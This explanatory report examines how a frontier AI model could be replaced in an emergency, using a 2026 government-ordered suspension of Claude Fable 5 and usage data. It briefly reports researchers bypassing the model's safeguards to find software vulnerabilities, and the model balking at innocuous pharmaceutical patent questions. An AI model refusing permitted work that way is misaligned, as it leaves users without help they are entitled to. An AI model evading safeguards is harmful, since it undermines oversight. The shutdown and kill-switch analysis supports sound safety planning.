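# Replacing a Frontier AI Model in an Emergency: Older Versions, Rival Models and Open-Weight Reserves

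## What it means to replace an AI model in an emergency

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models and sell access to them, and other organisations build them into software that writes code, answers customers' questions or summarises documents. Replacing such a model in an emergency means ending access to it at short notice while something else takes over its work. A withdrawal is the ending of access for all or most users, whether the developer chooses it or a government orders it. A substitute is a model that takes over the work well enough for the purpose.

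Developers routinely remove old models. They announce that a model will be withdrawn (deprecation) and set a date when access ends (retirement), so customers have time to move. In an emergency withdrawal, customers have only hours or days. Whether they can switch that quickly matters for AI safety because people often argue that society will come to rely on AI models so heavily that nobody will dare switch one off, even a dangerous one. The strength of that argument depends largely on what else could do the model's work.

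### How a request reaches a model

Suppose a customer types a question into an insurance company's claims chatbot. The company's application adds text, such as instructions and the claim file, and sends everything to an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model. One field of the request holds the model's name. The API belongs to a host, a firm that runs the model for customers such as the insurer. The host checks the insurer's account, usually passes the text through safety filters, and sends it to a server whose processors hold the model's weights in memory. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. The server splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and computes a reply one token at a time. This computation is called inference, to distinguish it from training.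 Hosts measure and bill use in tokens.

A model's host may be a different company from its developer, the company that trained it. Anthropic trains Claude, but the defence contractor Palantir hosted it inside secure US military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Several hosts may run the same model, and anyone with the hardware can host an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Some customers also put a router, or gateway, in front of the API. This software sends each request to one of several models or hosts, and it can perform failover, which means redirecting requests automatically when the first model or host fails.

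Replacing a model is more complicated when an agent depends on it. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its replies through other software, for instance by placing orders or changing a database. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone could halt such a system: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different parties control them, and the program and the model ordinarily run on different firms' servers. Halting the model therefore leaves the program running, perhaps with instructions already on their way to other systems. Perez treats this as a difficulty for stopping the system, but it partly helps with replacing the model, since the program can send its next request to another one. The hazard is that the new model may have to take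 over a half-finished job.

### How much gets withdrawn

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want AI kill switches without specifying what they would shut off. A switch could shut off anything from one feature to the whole industry's leading models, and the more it shuts off, the fewer substitutes remain.

The smallest withdrawal removes a feature. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists many measures of about this size, including filtering certain outputs, cutting off tools and capping the number of requests. Customers then need a substitute only for what was removed. Some products have this kind of substitution built in. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

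Withdrawing one version of a model leaves the developer's other versions as possible replacements. Returning to an earlier version is called a rollback. Withdrawing a whole family, meaning the versions and sizes that share much of their training, rules out most of these replacements. Product names don't reliably show whether a version or a family has been withdrawn. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that its other models would stay available.

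A customer or a government can also remove all of one developer's models, as the US Department of Defense set out to do when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave itself six months to get Claude off its classified networks. Rivals' models and open-weight models would still be available. The broadest case is the withdrawal of every frontier model at once. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need to be able to shut down dangerous systems rapidly in an emergency. If an order covered every frontier model, the only fallbacks would be weaker models, ordinary software and people.

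Legislators have started to list replacement alongside shutdown. A July 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) includes throttling, suspending or shutting down a system, disabling a capability, and moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version. The draft also mentions the risk of such a measure disrupting critical infrastructure. Congress has not passed the bill.

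### The argument that nobody will switch it off

Written out, the embedding argument has three premises.

1. Firms, governments and households hand more and more work to AI models, and lose the means of doing it any other way.
2. Switching a model off therefore becomes steadily more costly.
3. The people able to switch it off weigh that cost, and past some point they will refuse even when they have good reason to think the model dangerous.

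If all three hold, a dangerous model that has had time to spread will stay on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) perhaps makes this case most clearly. It argues that competition pushes everyone to automate, people lose the skills they would need to take back control, and AI becomes like the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, makes a comparison with the fossil fuel industry, which humans built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a shutdown would face political opposition, because whatever it damages is valuable to somebody, who then has a reason to fight it.

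The third premise has some support from people who study shutdown. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who thinks a local cutoff is probably trivial to build but that the incentives discourage using it. There is little historical evidence. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anything depended on either model, and they worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many applications depend on it.

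The argument's second premise is its weakest, because it moves from AI in general to one model. The passage in *Superintelligence Strategy* is about AI infrastructure as a whole. A single model is more like one power station than the grid, and when one station fails, others can pick up the load if they have spare capacity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes dependence seriously as an obstacle to shutdown, accepts that independent fallback systems, retained human skills and rehearsed transitions can make an interruption less harmful.

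A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let work done with model A be worth v_A a day, with substitute B v_B, and with no AI at all v_0. The withdrawal lasts T days, and B takes t days to bring into use. The available hardware lets B carry a share c of A's load, and the move itself costs S in money. Then

cost of withdrawal = t(v_A − v_0) + (T − t)[c(v_A − v_B) + (1 − c)(v_A − v_0)] + S

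With no substitute, the loss is T(v_A − v_0). With invented daily values of v_A = 100, v_B = 90 and v_0 = 40, a 30-day withdrawal loses 1,800. If B is working after two days and can carry the full load, the loss falls to 400 plus S. It is 1,100 plus S if B is working after two days but can carry only half the load, and 1,300 plus S if B can carry the full load but takes 20 days to arrive.

Growing dependence mostly lowers v_0, because people forget how to do the work themselves. This makes every day of the withdrawal more harmful if there is no substitute, but only the first two days if there is a good one. The first premise can therefore be true while the second is false for a particular model.

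O'Brien and colleagues note that a shutdown may break customers' applications and send those customers to a competitor. If a model is easy to replace, withdrawing it does less harm to society, but the developer stands to lose more business. Good substitutes therefore do more to help a government that wants to order a withdrawal than to encourage a company to make one voluntarily.

### What the reply needs

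Replacing a model in an emergency works only if the substitute can do the job, users can reach it in time, there is enough capacity to run it, and it doesn't have the flaw that caused the withdrawal.

A model that is easy to swap in may still be unable to do the job. *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model runs a weekly analysis of an energy crisis by operating several economic models. The language model could be replaced by changing one setting, with no new code. Of eight candidates from two providers, four produced complete analyses and four never returned a usable brief. Among the four that worked, one reached a clean result every week, while the others ran three to four times faster but succeeded in somewhat fewer weeks. It would help to know before an emergency which models fail, and general rankings are only a partial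 guide. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored near GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on a composite index when it came out, but warns that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can alter which model does better. A customer may therefore have to adapt its application even when two models score alike.

Reaching the substitute in time depends on preparation. A customer that already uses several models or developers in the same period, a practice called multihoming, has accounts and contracts in place. Other customers face a switching cost, which is the money, time and quality lost in moving work from one model to another. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that tools and data arrangements built around one model can make a customer dependent on one provider even in a market with several, and that routers reduce this dependence.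 Scientific American reported that installing a different model at the Pentagon is simple, but the replacement has to pass security reviews first, and each integration with Claude has to be removed piece by piece.

A replacement model also needs enough capacity, because a model that could take any one customer may be unable to take all of them. Headroom is the inference capacity that is free, or that hosts can quickly free, at the busiest time. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that if providers have limited capacity, the price of serving one more customer may rise sharply and lock that customer into its original provider. In a mass withdrawal, all of the model's customers would be looking for a replacement at the same time.

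The formula does not include the flaw. If B shares it, the withdrawal is just as disruptive and removes none of the danger. Two models may have correlated errors, meaning that they fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. A safety flaw may also come from training that both models share. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states the general requirement that a fallback be sufficiently independent of the failure it is there to address.

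### The cause decides which substitutes will do

| Cause of withdrawal | Substitutes that may serve | Substitutes that will not |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The same model on another host; an older version; a rival's model | Anything on the failed servers |
| Legal order | Any model outside the order | The same model from another host, if the order covers the model itself |
| Safeguard failure: users can get round the protections | A less capable model, often an older version; a model that resists the same trick | An equally capable model with the same weakness; an open-weight model whose safeguards users can strip out |
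| Dangerous behaviour by the model itself | A model with different training that passes tests for the same behaviour | An older version with the same flaw from common training |
| Stolen weights | A model whose weights the thief does not have | The same model on another host |
| Corrupted weights | A clean copy, or a version from before the tampering | Later copies, and models built from them |

An older version is a good answer to an outage, provided it runs on separate infrastructure. It can also be a good answer to a safeguard failure because it is less capable. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer discovering that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. They suggest keeping the model available to a list of safety-critical customers and moving everyone else to the previous generation. This rollback would be useless if both generations had learned the same flaw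 from common training, so their list of measures includes pulling earlier versions when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem.

If a model's weights are stolen, withdrawing the hosted model does not take the copy away from the thief. The reason to withdraw it would be that someone with the weights can study them for ways to attack the hosted service. Theft can also affect other developers. In another of the scenarios in *Deployment corrections*, attackers use one company's leaked model to break the filters on a second company's model, and officials and firms then have to discuss whether to remove or roll back other models on the market. A rival's model, otherwise the natural substitute, might then be removed or rolled back too.

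All this assumes that somebody knows the cause. The order Anthropic received in June gave no specific details of the government's concern. A customer choosing a substitute that evening could have complied with the law without knowing whether the substitute had the same problem.

### Substitution and redundancy

In substitution, one system replaces another, which then stops, while in redundancy both run so that either can cover for the other. Engineers like redundancy because it avoids a single point of failure, one part whose loss brings everything down. *Can't we just unplug it?* observes that they regard such a point as a devastating criticism of a design. But the essay also lists redundancy among the things that make a system hard to unplug, since anyone trying to stop it has to find and deal with every running part.

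If the second system is a different model that already handles a share of the work, customers know how well it performs, and withdrawing the first model means moving only that model's share. A second copy of the same model protects against an outage but hinders a withdrawal. For example, a router may be set to send requests to a second host whenever the first stops answering. This keeps the service up during an outage. But if the first host stopped because the model is dangerous, and the second is still running it, the router sends the traffic back to the dangerous model.

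## The nineteen-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government order cut off all users' access to one of the world's strongest models at a few hours' notice. This was probably the closest thing to a real test of emergency replacement. Most users seem to have coped well, but the circumstances were about as easy as they could have been.

### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, twelve days after Claude Opus 4.8, according to its *Release notes* (2026). At launch, Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as its next most capable model and said that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Fable 5's filters diverted queries to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

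The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic later found weaker models could also do.

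IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is timestamped about three and a half hours after the order arrived. Amazon's cloud service then removed both models in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told users of its router that it did not know whether the model would return. Customers who had arranged a second host for Fable 5 as a backup therefore lost access there too.

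Claude Marketplaces, a site for users of Claude, reported that during the suspension new sessions opened on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, while API requests that named Fable 5 returned errors. People using an app therefore got a replacement automatically, but a program with the model's name in its code failed until somebody changed the name, unless its developers had set up a fallback.

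### The terms of return

The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, first on Anthropic's own services and later through the other cloud hosts.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies for dangerous content. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests again went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, so the substitute still handled some of the work. Before the suspension, a lawyer writing for the law firm Steptoe had seen Fable 5 balk at innocuous patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceuticals. The lawyer found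 it even more prone to this afterward.

Subscribers also faced new limits. Anthropic at first let them spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to buy usage credits. It moved the date to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). By 20 July it had decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans, at about half the usual limits, and to require credits on the cheaper ones, as Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reported. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) attributed the original plan to concerns about computing capacity.

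These terms complicate any comparison of use before and after the suspension, because the model was new and offered on generous terms beforehand, but slightly more obstructive and rationed afterward.

### What happened to developers' output

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best measurement of how the suspension affected work. Hua treated the suspension as a natural experiment because an outside decision changed which model people could use while they kept working on much the same projects.

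The data are pull requests on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting the change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line naming the model it used. Hua found 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the three days before the shutdown. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who had named Opus 4.8 between 26 May and 15 July and had never named Fable 5.

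Hua's method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in the two groups. Suppose that the Fable 5 users' merge rate fell by three points when they lost the model, while the other group's rate fell by two points over the same dates. The extra one-point fall would be the estimated effect of the loss. In full, the model is

Y_it = α_i + γ_t + β₀P0_it + β₁P1_it + β₃P3_it + ε_it

Here Y_it is 1 if a pull request that developer i opened on day t was merged within seven days, and 0 if not. The term α_i absorbs lasting differences between developers, γ_t absorbs whatever affected everyone on a given day, and ε_it is the remaining error. The P terms mark pull requests by Fable 5 users in three periods: before the release (P0), while they first had the model (P1) and after its return (P3). The suspension is the baseline. The effect of access is (β₁ + β₃)/2, the average advantage of the two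 periods with Fable 5 over the period without it. The method assumes that, without the suspension, the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel.

The group switched quickly, mostly to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 appeared in 82.3% of the group's Claude-labelled pull requests before the shutdown and 0.9% during it, when Opus 4.8 appeared in 74.6%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and Fable 5 scored 80.0%. Yet access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points only (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), which is compatible with no effect.

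The developers did not visibly slow down either. Their pull requests, counted across all tools, averaged 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua had no reliable comparison group for these counts, so the figures can rule out a collapse in output but not a modest loss.

The result suggests that, in the previous section's cost formula, the gap in value between the lost model and its substitute (v_A − v_B) was small for this kind of work, and the delay in switching (t) was at most about a day. Hua attributes this to developers mostly handing over tasks that the older model could already do. Their pull requests give some support to this explanation, since developers did not write longer descriptions, mention more files or add a larger share of new features after upgrading to newer models.

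### How far to trust the null result

Even before Fable 5's release, the people who later used it got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the merge rate had little room to rise. Hua's interval looks narrow only because success was so common, and it includes effects that would matter to anyone doing the work. During the suspension about 8% of pull requests went unmerged, so an effect at the top of the interval, 4.3 points, would mean that losing Fable 5 had roughly doubled the share of failures, from about 4% to 8%.

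A merge is also a weak sign of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical gap between opening and merging was under half an hour. A merge therefore shows that the developer considered the job finished, but not whether the code was good or whether the developer spent extra time correcting Opus 4.8's work.

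Hua also tested outcomes with more room to change. About three quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and the estimated effect of access to Fable 5 on that share was 0.0 percentage points, with an interval from −5.8 to +5.8. Developers later reversed 0.3% of merged changes for each model, but that was only 17 reversals in total.

The main estimate counts every pull request equally, so prolific developers dominate it. Giving each developer equal weight raised the estimate to 3.7 points, with a very wide interval. Only one variant was statistically significant. It gave developers equal weight, included every pull request whether or not it named a model, and produced an estimate of 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). Among so many checks, one such result could easily be chance, but the typical user may have lost somewhat more than the main estimate indicates.

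The most serious gap in the data is that they mostly miss people who left Claude for a rival. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. Of the 253 developers who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened one with any Claude label, and Hua cannot tell which tool, if any, wrote the unlabelled ones. The 74.6% figure covers only the choice of Claude model among people who stayed with Claude.

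Hua's study of ordinary upgrades makes the small effect easier to believe. Across five upgrades in 2026, covering 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests, the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, while the merge rate of developers who switched changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). These developers chose when to switch, so the comparison is less clean than the suspension's, but the estimate is much more precise.

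### Where the older model fell short

Averages can hide individual losses. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes its writer's development workflow, which Fable 5 was making solid progress on until the shutdown. The work then stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the task. This is one person's account, without measurements, but Hua's data would miss a case like this because an abandoned project produces no pull request and so can't lower the share that gets merged.

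Tests outside coding suggest that such losses would vary by task, so a customer couldn't have judged them from any single ranking. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared models on open-ended business cases and found Fable 5 at 88.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, at 88.4%. Even a cheap substitute would apparently have been good enough for that kind of work. On a test of producing spreadsheets, presentations and memos, however, Fable 5 had a rating of 1,587 against Opus 4.8's 1,356, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. These are Elo ratings, and on the usual Elo scale a gap of 231 points means that the stronger side wins about four contests in five. On a third test, in which an agent has to improve other language models, Fable 5 scored 30.7%, below Opus 4.8's 34.1%.

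The organisations using Mythos 5 probably had more to lose. Anthropic had given this less restricted version to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Some US partners regained access after two weeks, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for others when the controls ended. Hua's sample of GitHub developers provides little evidence about these organisations.

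Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 42 minutes of raised error rates for the substitute model on 17 June, five days into the suspension. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported that several Claude models had errors at once on 23 June. Displaced Fable 5 users may not have caused these errors, since Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a nearly identical 43-minute incident on 6 June, before Fable 5 came out.

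### Whether customers left Anthropic

Data from OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to models from many developers, give a partial view of movement between companies. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post on the suspension, grouped 446 models by developer and calculated each developer's share of the tokens customers sent.

| Week in June | All traffic, trillions of tokens | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM models) | DeepSeek | Xiaomi | MiniMax | Tencent | Google | OpenAI |
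|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 12.3% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 14.3% | 15.6% | 13.2% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 14.3% | 11.6% | 11.3% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 15.1% | 11.3% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 4.5% |

Anthropic's share fell 3.1 points between the week of Fable 5's launch and the end of the month. The post's own numbers poorly support its conclusion that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of that share.

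The post gets some dates wrong. It puts Fable 5's return on 3 July, but Anthropic restored access on 1 July. It also says that GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, exactly one day after the ban, but the ban began on 12 June. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that Z.ai offered the model to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. Because the ban began partway through the table's launch week, 9–15 June, that week mixes about three days with Fable 5 and three days without it.

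The zeros in the Z.ai column are wrong as well. According to the same post, an older model, GLM-5.1, was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would be nearly 2% of the traffic. The column seems to count only GLM-5.2, since that model's daily figures roughly reproduce the later shares. Z.ai's share actually rose from about 2% to about 7%.

GLM traffic on OpenRouter fell to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day in the first three days after the shutdown, when Fable 5's users most needed an alternative. Two of those days were a weekend, but traffic was below normal on Monday too. It jumped on Tuesday 16 June, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, though at first most of it went to the older GLM-5.1. The post doesn't establish whether people or automatic routing caused the GLM-5.1 spike. Either way, the timing fits the launch of a cheap new model much better than a rush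 of Fable 5 users looking for a replacement.

Other developers also lost share in the same fortnight, though they were under no government order. MiniMax fell by 4.3 points, more than Anthropic did, and Tencent and DeepSeek each lost more than two. Anthropic's volume in the last week of June was 5.63 trillion tokens, below its launch-week peak of 5.95 trillion but well above the roughly 4.6 trillion of the week before the launch. According to Claude Marketplaces, Anthropic also retired two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, on 15 June, which could have sent some of their remaining users elsewhere.

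The suspension may still have contributed to GLM-5.2's success. Z.ai's announcement argued that access to frontier AI should not depend on rules that someone can revoke at any time, as i-SCOOP reported, so the company was using the suspension to help sell its model. That argument may well have persuaded some customers. But the launch and the suspension overlapped almost completely, so weekly shares can't separate their effects. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, because they already send their requests through a service that offers hundreds of them.

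Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, wrote that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the restrictions on Fable 5, and then recovered. Annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May. Many of the displaced users moved to an older Anthropic model, which must have reduced the loss.

### An easy case

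Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was suspended, which probably made it easier to replace. *Total Recall*, a commentary from the research firm Forrester, judged serious harm to business teams unlikely because most companies had not yet built the model into their products, but warned that the next suspension might come later in a model's life. Many of Hua's developers had also presumably been using the substitute, Opus 4.8, the week before, so they knew how it behaved and could keep the same accounts and surrounding software.

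This objection is largely right. The embedding argument concerns models that people have come to depend on, and nobody had had time to depend on Fable 5. The suspension shows that a developer can shut off a frontier model within hours and that individual programmers can fall back on its predecessor with little visible loss of output, but it can't show what would happen to a hospital or a bank that had spent a year fitting its systems to one model.

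A partial answer is that few frontier models now stay at the front for a year. Between 28 May and 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Programmers keep up with such changes. Hua counted 2,348 pull requests naming Opus 4.5 in January 2026 and 782 in February, while those naming its successor, Opus 4.6, rose from 13 to 4,639. People who change models this often normally have a recent predecessor they already know.

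Fable 5 did not win back all its users, either. In the two weeks after its return, it appeared in only 26.9% of the Claude-labelled pull requests from Hua's group. That figure probably understates its use, since another third of those pull requests carried a Claude label without a model name, mostly because of one developer's custom footer. The half-allowance rule, a US holiday and the launch of Sonnet 5 on 30 June also complicate the comparison. But the pattern lasted, and it extended well beyond programmers. Hammond cites the payments firm Ramp's data from 70,000 companies, in which Fable 5 levelled off at about 11% of spending on Anthropic's models. Analysts and investors blamed its price and older models' ability to handle most business work. In the Ramp figures that Willison reproduced, Opus 4.8 had the largest share of that spending in July, at 28%.

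## Finding out what depends on the model

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so its users had little trouble finding where they relied on it. After a year, a model may be running in places that its users have forgotten or never knew about. Early in 2026, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 executives responsible for AI and related technology. Only 9% said they had an excellent understanding of their AI dependencies, according to the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*. IBM sells systems meant to solve this problem, but the figure is believable because some dependencies are hard to see.

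### Where to look

Direct API use is the easiest to find. The host sends a bill, and the model's name appears in every request, so engineers can search invoices, logs and code. Staff subscriptions show up in expense claims and sign-on records, except where people use personal accounts for work. Okta, which sells sign-on software, says using personal accounts was common before companies bought official versions.

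Models inside purchased software are harder to trace because the supplier chooses the model and may change it without telling anyone, so the customer has to ask. This kind of dependence is probably growing. Wang, Kahl and Xu surveyed 100 executives at large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (2026) and found a continuing shift towards bought applications for most uses.

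Agents can also call other agents. A company's purchasing agent might send a request to a supplier's agent that runs on a model the company has no contract for. Long chains still seem unusual. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on 2026 data from users of Datadog's monitoring software, found that 59% of requests to agent applications made a single service call and 18% made three or more. These data probably don't include calls made inside a supplier's own systems.

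For each use, the inventory should record the harm from losing the model for an hour, a day and a month, any tested substitute, and how staff could do the work manually. It needs all three durations because harm rarely grows in proportion to time. Some work can wait a day but not a month, and some can't wait an hour. The IBM Institute for Business Value also recommends recording the time and cost of switching, and running drills in which staff work without the AI. Drills are better evidence of how much the work depends on the model than the system owner's opinion.

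A government would have to collect the same information from hospitals, banks, power companies and its own departments. Hosts could tell it which customers send the most traffic, but usually not what would go wrong if the traffic stopped. The government would also need to check how many organisations had named the same substitute, because a substitute that works for one of them may fail if they all switch to it at once.

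### A hospital with four uses

Here is what an inventory might look like for an invented hospital that uses one model in four ways.

| Use | An hour's loss | A day's loss | A month's loss | Tested substitute | Manual alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting discharge letters, through the API | Letters wait | Doctors stay late and some patients leave late | Fewer clinic appointments | A rival's model, checked on 200 old letters | Doctors write the letters |
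| Summarising documents, through staff subscriptions | None | Slight delays | Reports take longer | A second assistant that staff already have | Staff read the documents |
| Sorting patients' messages by urgency, in a purchased patient portal | An urgent message may sit unread | Several may | Nurses neglect other work | None; the supplier hasn't named its model | Nurses read every message |
| Ordering drugs, through an agent that calls a wholesaler's agent | None | A few late orders | Shortages of some drugs | One for the hospital's agent, none for the wholesaler's | Pharmacists order by phone |

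The hospital needs to replace the message sorting first, but a list made from its bills would leave that out and put discharge letters at the top, because they use the most tokens. If 600 messages arrive a day and a nurse takes two minutes to sort each one, sorting them by hand would take 20 hours of nursing a day. The hospital could probably find that time for a day or two, but over a month it would need nearly four extra full-time nurses.

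The drug-ordering agent also depends on the wholesaler's agent. The hospital could move its own agent to another model in an afternoon and still receive no drugs, because the wholesaler's agent would have stopped too. The manual alternatives would also be harder to use in a withdrawal than they look individually, because the hospital would need all of them at once. For example, the doctors writing letters late into the evening would also be the ones nurses consulted about urgent messages.

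### How firms divide their use

Outsiders rarely see inventories like this, so economists have to infer dependence from usage. The most detailed attempt so far, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), combines public data from OpenRouter with records of individual firms' use of Microsoft's Azure cloud service from July 2023 to June 2025.

In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms put over 90% of their use on a single model, although a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms using more than one model were experimenting with other models rather than relying on several.

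A second model that handles 5% of a firm's traffic is of some use in an emergency, but the firm has probably tried it on only a few tasks.

The Azure figures could be too high or too low. Azure didn't offer Anthropic's models in this period, so a firm that used OpenAI's models there and Claude through Amazon would count as using one model. A firm with two OpenAI models would count as multihoming, even though withdrawing all of OpenAI's models would leave it with no model.

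An app's total combines the choices of many people, so it can show a mix of models even when each user relies on only one. This would happen if half of a coding app's users always chose Claude and the other half always chose Gemini. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier paper, gives a more optimistic impression because it looks at apps rather than individual users. It found that two coding apps and two chat apps on OpenRouter all used a mix of models.

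### What new models displaced

Both papers also looked at what happened to existing models when a new one came out. This is useful because customers who switch models evidently regard the new one as a substitute for the old. Demirer and colleagues compared use of the new model with use of the five most popular existing ones, from 20 days before the launch to 20 days after.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one-for-one as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later displaced 3.7 in the same way, though many customers stayed with 3.7. On Azure, the share of customers using the other popular models fell steeply as soon as GPT-4o launched in May 2024.

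Other launches, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, seem mostly to have added new use and displaced very little. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week, helped by being free in a popular coding app. The effect of Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear, because use of DeepSeek's model and Claude 3.7 levelled off as it grew, but without a visible break at its launch. The method can't rule out coincidences, such as a large app joining OpenRouter in the same week as a launch.

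These patterns suggest that many of a model's users would turn first to its predecessor, as many of Fable 5's did. They are much weaker evidence about rivals, because a customer who was content with Claude had no reason to try Gemini when a better Claude came out, but would have a very good reason if Anthropic withdrew every version.

*What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech's report on a workshop where Fradkin presented this work, describes it as surprising that older models keep so many users on a platform where switching models is easy. It suggests that testing a new model may be expensive, or that customers have built their applications around the old one. If the second explanation is right, the people still using an old model may be the hardest to move in an emergency.

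### What prices can and can't tell a planner

Many customers could apparently make do with less than the best model. Demirer and colleagues rated models on an index that combines eight benchmarks. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but models scoring about 0.6 or less handled 90% of OpenRouter's tokens. Average scores by task ranged from 0.51 for programming to 0.32 for translation. Clark, an OpenRouter executive quoted in Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026), calls tasks that gain nothing from a newer model "intelligence-saturated". OpenRouter profits when customers shop around, but its usage data support his point. An inventory could note how capable a model each use needs.

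Two models with the same index score aren't necessarily interchangeable. Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Either the index doesn't measure something customers care about, or customers distrust open-weight models for reasons such as privacy and weak support.

The same study estimated a price elasticity, the percentage change in use that follows a 1% change in price. The data were daily prices and token counts for open-weight models sold by several hosts. Leaving out terms for speed and other features of the service, the equation is

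log Q_imt = β log P_imt + γ_mt + δ_im + ε_imt

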